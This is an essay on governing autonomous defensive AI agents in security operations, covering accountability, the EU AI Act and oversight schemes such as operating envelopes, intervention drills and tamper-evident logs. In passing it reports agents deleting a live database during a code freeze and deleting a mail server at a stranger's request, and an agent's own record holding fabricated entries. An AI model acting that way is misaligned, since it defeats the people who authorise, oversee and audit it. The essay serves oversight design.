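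A middle answer appears once the SOC stops choosing alerts at random. Suppose a missed attack through a laptop costs $50,000 and six minutes of an analyst's time cost $5. With the same error rates, and ignoring the damage done while she decides, the cheapest policy depends on the chance that an alert is real:

| Chance that the alert is real | Cheapest response for a laptop |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.03% | Close it without review |
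| Between about 0.03% and 3.6% | Send it to an analyst |
| Above about 3.6% | Isolate the laptop at once |

The analyst gets the doubtful cases between the two limits, and the software handles the rest. If a real attack would do $5,000 of extra damage during the wait for an analyst, the upper limit falls to about 1.9%. The limit would be much higher for a payments server, where a mistake costs far more. Fatigue also changes the limits, because an analyst who approves too many false alarms and misses too many attacks at the end of a long queue should get fewer cases.

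The weak point of any such policy is the software's estimate of how likely an alert is to be real. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI triage systems on 1,247 alerts and found that they often dismissed real attacks when their searches returned no records. Of 225 investigations of real attacks, between 97 and 208 included at least one empty search, depending on which of five existing approaches was used, compared with ten for the paper's own system. An empty search may mean that nothing happened, or that the system searched for the wrong thing. A SOC could send every alert that produces an empty search to an analyst, whatever probability the software gives it, and compare the attacks this catches with the hours it takes.

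## Who answers for an action no person approved

A hospital might want a person to approve containment even if the approval step makes its decisions slightly worse. If a defensive agent disconnects the records server and a patient then gets the wrong drug, the family will want to know who decided to disconnect the server, and they are unlikely to be satisfied with the answer that the software did.

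The argument from accountability starts from the premise that somebody should answer for a decision that harms people. It is unfair to hold anyone responsible for a decision they neither knew about nor controlled. Software cannot answer for a decision, since it has no money to pay compensation and no career to lose. A person must therefore take part in any decision that could do serious harm.

Accountability also changes what people do before anything goes wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes, defends and tests software, argues that someone who expects to justify a deployment behaves differently from a system that only pursues a score. The paper draws on philosopher Andreas Matthias's idea of a "responsibility gap". As a system learns more of its behaviour in training, its designers control less of it, and it becomes harder to blame them fairly for what the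 system does.

### Whether the person must act at the time

Even if the argument that a person must take part is right, it doesn't establish when they must do so. It also conflates legal liability with blame. Legal liability often requires neither knowledge nor control. An employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's careless crash even though no manager was in the van, and a hospital could owe compensation for its security agent's mistakes on the same principle. Blame does require knowledge and control, but a person can have both before the agent acts. A head of security who lets an agent isolate any machine in the hospital knows that it might wrongly isolate the records server, and could have excluded that server.

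How well the person who approves an autonomous agent can foresee the harm it might do depends on the limits she sets. She cannot predict every step the agent will take, but if every permitted action affects only staff laptops, she knows roughly how bad the result could be and can reasonably answer for it. If the agent may change anything on the network, she has accepted outcomes that nobody has thought of, and her approval is a much weaker reason to hold her responsible.

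The limits also have to be enforced. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts a trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database during a declared code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. People with the authority to order the freeze had done so in advance, but it gave them no control because the agent could still delete the database. The vendor responded by automatically separating live data from test data, making changes easier to undo, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

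Early authorisation has another weakness, which *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls temporal displacement. A commander authorises a system some time before it acts, and can later claim not to have known what it would do. A hospital's head of security could make the same excuse. It is less convincing if the hospital recorded what she permitted, what the tests had shown her and when she last reviewed the permission.

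### The governance latency gap

For some actions a person can only take part in advance. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system must act faster than the human judgement, authorisation or accountability procedures that the rules rely on. If approval takes a time t₁ and the action is only useful before a time t₂, the gap exists whenever

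t₁ > t₂

An organisation may be able to approve actions on a staff laptop in time if it cuts approval from hours to minutes. If software has 100 milliseconds to act, a five-minute approval would have to become 3,000 times faster, which no reform of the approval process will achieve.

The main example is an electricity substation. A defensive system watches the substation's control data and network traffic and detects what look like malicious commands to the protection relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when an electrical fault occurs. When its confidence passes a threshold that people set beforehand, it takes milliseconds to isolate parts of the network, reroute control traffic, block outside addresses and set up decoys. It doesn't change the relays' own logic or the physical switches, because that needs human authorisation. No operator approved the containment, which might still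 contribute to disruption elsewhere.

Yazdinejad and colleagues use the scenario, which they call "intentionally stylized", to show where four assumptions behind existing rules fail. The scenario does not describe a real incident, and they regard fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

| Assumption | What happens at the substation |
|---|---|
| A person makes an accountable decision | The software selects the response, which designers, vendors and operators all shaped earlier |
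| People escalate an incident by notifying those affected first | The software blocks traffic before anyone can warn a neighbouring operator |
| People can follow a decision as it happens | Investigators reconstruct it afterwards from logs and records of the model |
| Effects and responsibility stay within one territory | Containment in one country disrupts a system in another |

The first and third assumptions fail for much simpler software too. When a playbook isolates a laptop at three in the morning, nobody makes the decision at the time, and the team works out what happened from the logs. For decades, protection relays have cut off power without human approval. People accept this because an engineer chose the trigger and the response, and can defend the choice. Yazdinejad and colleagues exclude fixed playbooks from their definition of agentic defence for a similar reason, since a playbook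 has no discretion.

Speed and discretion therefore cause different problems. Speed prevents anyone from approving an action at the time, but accountability is still fairly clear if the system has only one permitted response, because someone chose that response beforehand. When an agent has hundreds of permissions, it is hard to find anyone who chose the particular response, even if the agent is slow.

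Millisecond deadlines are also unusual. Even the fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded in 2025 took 27 seconds. A substation may have less time because a malicious command can take effect as soon as a relay receives it. The scenario is a good reason to let software act alone on a few systems where physical damage follows immediately, but it doesn't justify letting an agent suspend office accounts without a person's approval. The paper's remedy is to settle accountability when people design the system, through four governing principles. The first is to declare limits on what the system may do.

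### When the approver takes the blame

Adding an approver can make accountability worse. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them, and described how people may wrongly attribute an action to someone who had little control over it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains in its account of Elish's work that in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. An Observer column of the same name applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber car.

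A SOC could easily put an analyst in this position. Suppose she reviews 200 containment requests in an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.4 minutes, and 1% of them are mistaken. If she catches 46% of the mistakes, as the analysts in Bono's trial did, she will approve about one mistaken request a day, or nearly 240 in a working year of 220 days. Sooner or later one of them will shut down something important, and the log will show her name beside it, even though her employer could have predicted this from her workload.

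The vendor and the managers benefit from that log entry because it makes a flaw in the product or the staffing look like one analyst's error. The injured patient's family gets the wrong person's name, and nobody has a reason to fix the cause.

This doesn't excuse every approver. An analyst deserves some of the blame if she had twenty minutes, a clear record of the planned work and the authority to refuse, but clicked "approve" without reading anything. Her responsibility should depend on whether her oversight was effective. To judge that fairly after an incident, an organisation needs a record of what was on her screen, how long she had and what she clicked.

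### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The current text, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires designs that let people effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. The provider, which is the Act's term for a vendor or developer, must supply it in a form that enables the overseers to:

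- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build some into the product and leave others to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

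Article 14 requires human confirmation beforehand only when a deployer wants to act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a security camera. Two competent people must then verify the match separately, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An agent that isolates laptops could therefore comply if an analyst watches it and can stop it.

Limits set in advance also count towards oversight. The EU law's recital on human oversight (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the law), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override. But Article 14 refers to oversight during use, so limits alone are probably not enough. An agent that runs all night with nobody able to reach the stop button would be hard to defend.

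A "safe state" is easier to define for a factory machine than for a defensive agent. If an analyst stops the agent after it has isolated three of ten infected computers, the intruder still has the other seven. If stopping the agent also reconnects the first three, the intruder regains those too. The provider has to work out beforehand what the agent should leave in place when someone interrupts it.

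Article 14's duty on automation bias is weak, because being aware of a bias does not remove it. Having analysts decide before they see the agent's verdict would probably help more. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it does little to settle who should answer for the harm that still occurs, or who should pay for it.

### Whether security tools fall under it

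Most autonomous security tools do not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. One part of the Act's high-risk list covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*.

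The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this exclusion to tools that act as well as those that only monitor. Their examples include a honeypot (a decoy that attracts intruders) that neutralises threats in real time. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives further examples.

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
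| Honeypot that neutralises cyber threats in real time | No |
| Monitor that alerts security staff to intrusions on an electricity grid's network | No |
| Fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Anomaly detector that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes |

The substation agent falls somewhere between these examples. It exists partly to stop attackers, and the draft guidelines exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. But it also exists to prevent cascading power failures, and it reroutes the traffic that controls the grid. The grid monitor that the Commission excludes, by contrast, only alerts staff and runs independently of the systems that control the physical grid.

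A new definition could also make the agent a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the second criterion can cover systems whose stated purpose has nothing to do with safety. An agent that could black out a town by mistake seems to meet it. However, the draft guidelines require a direct safety role in critical infrastructure, so the question is open. Marketing may matter too. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a provider's sales materials help determine a system's intended purpose, so a vendor that advertises its agent as a way to prevent blackouts will struggle to argue that it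 is solely for cybersecurity.

The draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk in this category only if a member state has formally identified its user as a critical entity, so the same agent could be high-risk at one electricity company and not at another. Under the guidelines, human involvement does not take a system out of the category, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules simply by adding an approval button. This is hard to reconcile with another of the Commission's examples, an anomaly detector for grids that falls outside the category because a human operator checks its findings.

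Security tools might enter the high-risk list in other ways. The list includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, which could cover software that scores staff as possible insider threats. It also includes some AI inside regulated products, and Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that an earlier Commission document treated cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk on this basis. That document predates the new definition of a safety component, so it is a poor guide to how the Commission would decide now.

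None of this is in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A further exemption lets a vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Security companies update their products constantly, so many agents may lose the exemption quickly, depending on whether a new language model counts as a significant change.

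Even in final form, the Commission's guidelines would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission is monitoring proposals to extend the critical infrastructure category to systems that keep infrastructure reliable and running, a description that might fit many defensive agents. For now, Article 14 does not require a company to have anyone watch an agent that isolates office laptops.

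### Deployer, vendor and managed-service provider

Many organisations pay an outside company, a managed-service provider, to monitor their networks, so at least three parties may have contributed to a mistaken action. The vendor built the agent, and the hospital, as deployer, decided which systems it could act on. The managed-service provider may have tuned the agent's settings and been on duty when it acted.

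*SecODD* spreads responsibility for a mistaken containment among such parties and proposes a formula for apportioning it. The questions behind the formula are probably more useful than any exact percentage: whether the action was within the authorised limits, whether a qualified person could have intervened in time, and whether anyone had rehearsed reversing it. If the hospital allowed the agent to isolate its records server, and the agent did so on weak evidence, the hospital and the vendor are both partly responsible. If the hospital had excluded the server and the agent isolated it anyway, the vendor is mainly at fault. If an alarm rang for an hour at the managed-service provider and nobody looked, the provider should answer for most of that delay.

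Anyone who manipulates an agent becomes a fourth party who may be responsible for its actions. In tests described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The paper leaves open whether responsibility belongs to the owner, the person who made the request or the organisation that deployed the agent. When a criminal tricks a defensive agent, the criminal deserves most of the blame but is unlikely to pay for the damage. The hospital and its suppliers will have to divide that cost because they made the trick possible.

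The AI Act's definitions do not fully settle who counts as the deployer. Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal use. Suppose a managed-service provider runs one agent from its own console for 40 clients, including a hospital. The hospital looks like the deployer if it can change the agent's permissions and switch it off, but the provider looks more like one if the hospital can only telephone and ask. Each could reasonably think the other was responsible for oversight, so they should agree in writing who is responsible before the agent goes live.

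Contracts may also leave a customer paying for the vendor's mistake. Suppose a flaw in the agent shuts down a payments server and costs a company $500,000, but its contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $60,000. If a court enforces the limit, the company bears the other $440,000, even though the vendor was entirely at fault. Only the vendor can fix the flaw, but it has less reason to do so because it pays only 12% of the loss. Requiring an analyst to approve containment would not change the vendor's incentive.

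### Actions that reach other people's systems

An organisation can authorise an agent to isolate its own computers because it has the right to isolate them itself. It has no such right over a stranger's computer, so it cannot authorise an agent to act there. In most countries it is a crime to enter someone else's system without permission, even if an attack is coming from it. The owner is often another victim, since intruders tend to route attacks through machines they have already taken over, and an agent that wiped such a machine might destroy a dentist's appointment records.

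Human approval does not solve this problem. An analyst in the loop has no more authority over the dentist's server than the agent does. She needs permission from its owner, or help from a public authority with the legal power to act.

Blocking traffic is less clear-cut. A company that blocks a foreign address at its own firewall acts only on its own equipment, and the effect on outsiders is usually small. A grid operator or large cloud company can disrupt thousands of others with a similar action, so for these operators the reach of an action matters more than who owns the equipment. When Google suspended Railway's account, for example, it acted on its own platform, but Railway's customers went offline.

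International law may apply if an autonomous response has effects across a border. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that sovereignty and attribution depend on identifiable human intent, which an autonomous response lacks. That claim seems too strong where a government runs the agent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* cites the UN's articles on state responsibility, under which a state answers for the conduct of its own organs. If a military cyber command operates the agent, the agent's actions are therefore the state's, even though a program carried them out. The paper still finds a gap in accountability within the state, because the commander who authorised the system can disclaim knowledge of what it did.

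Private operators are harder to fit into these rules. Yazdinejad and colleagues expect private infrastructure companies to run most defensive agents, while the UN's norms for cyberspace mainly cover the behaviour of states. A state does not generally answer for a private company's conduct unless it directed or controlled it. If a private grid operator's agent causes a blackout in a neighbouring country, that country's government may have no obvious state to hold responsible, although it could still complain that the operator's government failed to take reasonable care. Under European Union rules on cross-border electricity flows, however, cyber-related electricity crises are not a purely national task.

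Escalation is the most serious danger. The neighbouring government sees its grid fail during a political crisis and does not know whether the cause is an attack, a fault or somebody else's automatic defence. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that it may read the containment as hostile, and that the software can change the situation before diplomats speak. Tracing the operator may also take time. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts, nearly 90 each, and argues that authorship and accountability become much harder to trace at that scale.

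The risk is greater when a state's agents go beyond defence. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 envisages this, pairing network defence with "disruption". Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, which is mainly about offensive agents, describes an operation that spreads beyond its intended targets, or that a rival mistakes for an attack on its nuclear command systems. It recommends requiring executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations. A SOC analyst would be the wrong person to approve such an operation, however much time and evidence she had, because she has no authority to risk a conflict between states.

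## Limiting what the machine may do and making intervention possible

An organisation can give a defensive agent different powers for different actions. It can let the agent isolate staff laptops immediately, require human approval before the agent touches a payments server, and forbid it to act on anybody else's systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise ties human decisions to the risk and reversibility of each action.

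*Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy an action should have: how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone could undo it, how soon the agent must act, whether an independent check exists, and how much an attacker can influence the evidence. An agent could rank alerts without supervision, because ranking changes nothing on the network. It could isolate a live server under supervision if the organisation had tested automatic restoration, but would otherwise need approval. A human would always have to decide on changes to the agent's own limits.

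The most detailed scheme for a security operations centre (SOC) is *SecODD*, which the South Korean researchers Jina Kang, Jeong-Han Yun and Hyesong Choi published in October 2026. It borrows the idea of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the conditions in which the car should be able to drive safely, such as certain areas and times of day. Guidance from the University of York adds that the car must detect when those conditions no longer hold, and then hand control to a driver or reach a safe state.

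### The operating envelope

The equivalent for a defensive agent is its operating envelope, the declared set of assets, times, data and actions within which it may act. Let A be the classes of asset, T the times, D the levels of data sensitivity and R the possible responses. The envelope E is then

E ⊆ A × T × D × R

The product on the right contains every combination of one item from each set, and the organisation authorises only some of them. Three kinds of asset, two periods, two levels of data and four responses give 48 combinations. Authorising combinations is safer than keeping four separate lists, because a manager who put "servers" on one list and "isolate" on another would authorise the agent to isolate servers, even if she only wanted it to slow their traffic.

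*SecODD* fills in an envelope for one company:

| | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers that run no live service; test accounts | Access roles for live systems; customer-facing services | Two people must approve |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, new releases, change freezes | The agent can only advise if its information about planned changes is missing or out of date |
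| Data | Public, internal or low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets | Someone must give explicit authorisation beforehand |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation; change policies across several customers' systems | The company loses its due-care status |

The four dimensions leave out the number of actions, so an agent that may isolate one laptop may also isolate all 2,000. At $200 for each mistaken isolation, that would cost $400,000, almost as much as wrongly shutting down the payments server in the earlier example. A cap of 20 laptops an hour would limit the loss to $32,000 over an eight-hour night.

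Something other than the agent has to enforce these limits. In *PocketAgents*, the agent can only submit a report, and separate software with fixed rules decides whether to act on it. The software checks that the requested action is on the agent's list. It can also check that the target appears in the evidence the agent received, so an attacker can't use the agent to isolate a machine unrelated to the alert. But an attacker who plants false evidence about a laptop may still get that laptop isolated.

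### Four control states and three tiers

*SecODD* places the agent in one of four control states at any moment and assigns each deployment to one of three tiers according to the most powerful state it uses.

| Control state | What the agent may do | Tier and duties |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions for a person to decide on | Tier 1: ordinary AI governance |
| Reversible | Act alone if someone can undo the action within a set time | Tier 2: risk assessment, override, logs, rollback and safety updates |
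| High-impact | Take serious actions that people authorised in advance and must review afterwards | Tier 3: all of the due-care conditions, plus formal authorisation, independent validation, financial cover and reporting |
| Halt | Almost nothing, because the system has reduced its authority to a minimum | No tier of its own |

An agent can change state without changing tier. For example, a tier 2 agent that normally isolates laptops by itself would drop to the advisory state if it lost its connection to the company's change calendar.

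A human is in the loop in the advisory state, and either on the loop or out of it in the reversible state, depending on whether anyone is watching. The high-impact state is harder to classify. Its definition requires authorisation in advance and review afterwards, but the scheme also requires two people to approve high-impact actions on identities or customer-facing systems. A human is in the loop if they approve each action, but if they approve a whole class of actions beforehand, as with a playbook, nobody may be involved when the agent acts. An organisation adopting the scheme would have to specify which kind of approval it means.

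### Whether anyone can intervene in time

A dashboard with a stop button doesn't show that anyone could use the button in time. *SecODD* therefore proposes measuring an intervention probability, the chance that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set time:

P(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within the limit | control state s, time t]

Suppose a company sets a limit of five minutes and runs ten drills. In each one the agent wrongly isolates a machine, and the company times how long an analyst takes to reverse it. The override latencies, in minutes, are

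1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 12, 25, 40

Six of the ten drills meet the limit, so the estimated intervention probability is 60%. The median of 3.5 minutes is within the limit, but *SecODD*'s audit requires the 95th percentile to be within it too, and the slowest drill took 40 minutes.

If the six fast drills took place during the day and the four slow ones at night, the problem is larger than the average suggests, because the analysts met the limit every time by day and never at night, using the same dashboard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The company could put another analyst on the night shift, or narrow the envelope at night so that the tool can do less harm before a slow override.

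Ten drills are also too few to show that analysts reliably meet the limit. Even if all ten had met it, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. The company would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that analysts meet the limit at least 95% of the time.

The drills will overstate the probability if analysts know that the isolation is a mistake. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts caught only 46% of the agent's false alarms. If these analysts noticed the same share of mistaken isolations and reversed 60% of those in time, they would prevent a long outage in about 28% of cases. *SecODD* would estimate the probability from acknowledgement logs, staff availability and tests of the override channel, but an acknowledgement shows only that somebody clicked. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting mistakes without warning, which would measure whether the analysts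 notice them.

Many requests for help can also arrive at once. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of the power cut, and a surge in requests caused a backlog that left some cars waiting and added to congestion.

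A SOC could have the same trouble. Suppose an agent wrongly isolates 30 servers at once, and two analysts need three minutes each to reverse an isolation. They can restore only two servers within five minutes, so the intervention probability is about 7%, even though each override would pass if tested on its own. The order of the reversals matters too. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Similarly, an analyst may have to restore the login server before anybody can use the other 29.

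### Rehearsed rollback

Intervening in time does little good if the analyst cannot restore the system. *SecODD* requires a rehearsed rollback for every action that the agent treats as reversible. The playbook must state which systems depend on the target, what privileges the repair needs, the order of restoration and how to check that it worked. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent may not take that kind of action until the organisation has retested the rollback.

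*SecODD* measures recovery time from when someone begins the rollback, so it excludes the time taken to notice the mistake. If an analyst takes 40 minutes to step in and restoring the payments server takes another ten, the reported recovery time is ten minutes, but customers lose 50 minutes of service. At $100,000 an hour, that outage costs about $83,000.

*SENTINEL-RL* requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes and attaches the script to the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. It also tests each action on a simulated copy of the network first, to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server, which computers need to find one another by name. The simulation can catch such a mistake only if the copy includes the relevant dependency.

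### Records the agent cannot rewrite

After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent saw, which version of the software was running and who tried to stop it. *SecODD* requires tamper-evident logs, which make later changes detectable. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

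A hash chain doesn't reveal an entry that the agent never wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the record that an agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain on that record flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. For high-impact agents, *SecODD* recommends sending evidence through a one-way channel to a store that the agent cannot change, which would help here. The organisation should also compare the agent's log with another system's, such as the firewall's record of which computers lost their connection.

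Approvals also need records separate from the agent's own. Zhao distinguishes a click in the agent's chat window from a permission that an independent server issues for one specific action. If an analyst approves isolating laptop 17 and the agent isolates server 3 instead, only the independent server's record proves what she approved.

*SecODD*'s audit passes when at least 95% of the required evidence is available, and every item counts equally. An investigator who found 19 of 20 items would therefore pass the organisation even if the missing item were the approval.

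### Halting safely

An operator must be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels, and halting must reduce the agent's authority without giving attackers a new way in. Two consoles that use the company's ordinary login are not independent if the agent can suspend the operators' accounts.

Stopping can itself be dangerous, as a crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition" and dragged her about 20 feet. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the remote staff connected when the taxi was already moving again, and argues that it should have needed their permission to move. According to a record from the US road safety regulator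 NHTSA, Cruise then recalled the software because it could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should have stayed still.

The taxi's designers had chosen a safe state that suited ordinary trouble but was wrong with a person under the car. An organisation should therefore test its halt procedure during simulated attacks and failed containments, as well as on a healthy network. Any automatic steps the agent would normally take after a halt, such as restarting services, should wait for a person unless delay is clearly worse.

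### Seven conditions of due care

*SecODD* combines these controls into a "Mitigation Safe Harbor" with seven conditions. The organisation must:

1. declare a versioned operating envelope and a list of forbidden actions
2. authorise high-impact actions in advance and have people review them within the time limit
3. obtain independent tests, including simulated attacks and a "shadow mode" in which the agent chooses actions but doesn't carry them out
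4. keep tamper-evident logs of inputs, software versions, commands and overrides
5. install safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline
6. rehearse rollback and overrides on a published schedule, with more than one override channel
7. report incidents to the relevant registry at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang, Yun and Choi present the seven conditions as evidence of due care, and say explicitly that meeting them does not confer automatic legal immunity. This differs from a safe harbour in law, which usually protects anyone who meets its conditions. A hospital that satisfied all seven could still owe a patient compensation. A commentary from SANS goes further and calls for a real safe harbour for organisations whose AI defences meet a certifiable standard. That would give organisations a stronger reason to comply, but could leave injured patients with nobody liable to compensate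 them.

The conditions are better at exposing missing controls than bad decisions. An organisation could declare a reckless envelope, document it perfectly and still satisfy the first condition. The independent tests are the best protection against this, if the testers are allowed to criticise the envelope as well as the agent's behaviour within it.

For each action after an incident, *SecODD* calculates a score for how strongly the evidence points to the organisation that deployed the agent:

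L = α × (1 if the action was outside the envelope, otherwise 0) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (1 if a due-care condition failed, otherwise 0)

P is the intervention probability, and policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. With all three weights set to 1, an action outside the envelope, a 95% intervention probability and no failed condition, L is 1.05. Nearly all of that comes from the action being outside the envelope, so investigators know to look there first, but the score does not determine how much anyone should pay.

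### Two failures worked through on paper

*SecODD* applies the scheme to two invented incidents. Kang, Yun and Choi reasoned through each case from its assumptions but did not test the scheme in a working SOC.

The first is the **mistaken ransomware isolation** mentioned earlier, in which a tier 2 agent mistakes the mass file-renaming of an approved migration for ransomware. The agent isolates an important application server, ends users' sessions and freezes a service principal (an account that software uses to log in), and customers lose a service.

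The audit finds that the agent acted outside its envelope because it had no current information about the migration. The logs, override times and rollback all pass. The organisation is mainly responsible because it failed to connect the agent to its change records. The supplier should also have tested how sensitive the agent was to such changes. The remedies are to switch the agent to the advisory state whenever change information is missing, and to require two independent signs of ransomware before containment.

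This result depends on how the auditors classify the action. *SecODD* cites freezing a service principal on a critical system as its example of a high-impact action, yet the scenario places the agent in the reversible state. If the auditors followed the definition, the freeze would need approval from two people, and the human-oversight check might fail. An organisation therefore has a reason to understate the impact of its agent's actions, so an outside auditor should check the classification first.

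The second incident is a mass lockout. Many login systems require a short code that the user's phone and the server each calculate from the time, and that changes about every 30 seconds. After maintenance, the two clocks drift apart and correct codes start to fail. A tier 3 agent misclassifies the failures as an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the whole organisation.

Here the agent fails the audit on both its operating envelope and human oversight. It had no maintenance signal and no cap on how many accounts it could revoke, and it had not been tested on clock drift. Nobody heard about the problem until after the lockout. The main remedy is to take organisation-wide revocation away from the agent. The SOC supervisor and the person responsible for the login system would both have to approve any high-impact action on identities. During maintenance, the agent could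 still limit the rate of login attempts, block a particular source or ask users for further proof of identity.

In the Microsoft lockouts of April 2025, described earlier, work on the login system came shortly before alerts that looked like evidence of an attack, as in the invented case. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), Microsoft found its token-logging error on a Friday and invalidated the affected tokens, and the false alerts followed on the Sunday.

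### Four principles for critical infrastructure

In a July 2026 paper for Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, Yazdinejad and colleagues introduced the idea of the governance latency gap. They start from power grids instead of office networks, and their four principles overlap with much of *SecODD*.

| Principle | How it would work | Closest part of *SecODD* |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded autonomy | List permitted actions and untouchable assets; set time limits and safe fallbacks | Operating envelope |
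| Escalation thresholds | Bring in a person when time, uncertainty, risk or outside effects pass a limit | Control states and override limits |
| Auditability | Keep records that outsiders can use to reconstruct each decision | Tamper-evident logs |
| Cross-border coordination | Warn neighbouring operators; agree channels, terms and standards beforehand | No direct equivalent |

The paper writes its escalation principle as a rule. The agent must escalate and restrict its own actions if

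t > T, or confidence < τ₁, or risk > τ₂, or externality > τ₃

Here t is how long the agent has been acting alone, and externality means the effect on other people's systems. Passing any one limit is enough. Even if an agent is 99% sure of an attack, its confidence does not offset the risk that its response could disrupt a neighbouring grid.

Adding limits also causes more unnecessary escalations. If each of the four tests wrongly triggers in 5% of harmless cases, independently of the others, at least one will trigger in about 19% of those cases. Yazdinejad and colleagues therefore propose measuring both false and missed escalations.

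An agent that reaches its escalation threshold must either request authorisation or switch to a mode with less authority. In a substation with milliseconds to spare, a person's answer would arrive too late, so crossing the threshold triggers whatever the machine does by default. The grid operator has to choose that default beforehand, knowing that doing less could also cause a blackout.

The paper also proposes ending autonomous action after a set period unless a person renews it. This limits the harm if the agent has blocked a genuine supplier. But if the agent has isolated an infected computer overnight and nobody renews the isolation, reconnecting the computer would let the intruder back in. An operator could let blocks on outside addresses expire but keep suspect computers isolated, and call someone in before the limit runs out.

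The paper's main addition is cross-border coordination. If a grid operator warns its neighbour within minutes, in terms both have agreed, the neighbour is less likely to mistake an automatic disconnection for an attack. Such warnings require agreements between companies and perhaps governments.

### Envelopes that go out of date

An agent's permissions can become outdated even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose a hospital lists 400 machines that its agent may isolate, and each month 2% of them take on an important new role. If nobody updates the list, after six months the agent will still be allowed to isolate about 46 machines that it should leave alone.

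*SecODD* deals with part of this problem by versioning the envelope and restricting the agent when information about planned changes is stale. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a more general remedy. The organisation records the evidence that justifies each of the agent's powers and the conditions that evidence assumes. When a condition changes, software recalculates the agent's authority and gives it a new version number. The software can then reject actions approved under an older version. If at 2:00 an analyst approves isolating a server, and at 2:05 that server becomes the hospital's only working backup, the agent could not use the approval at 2:06.

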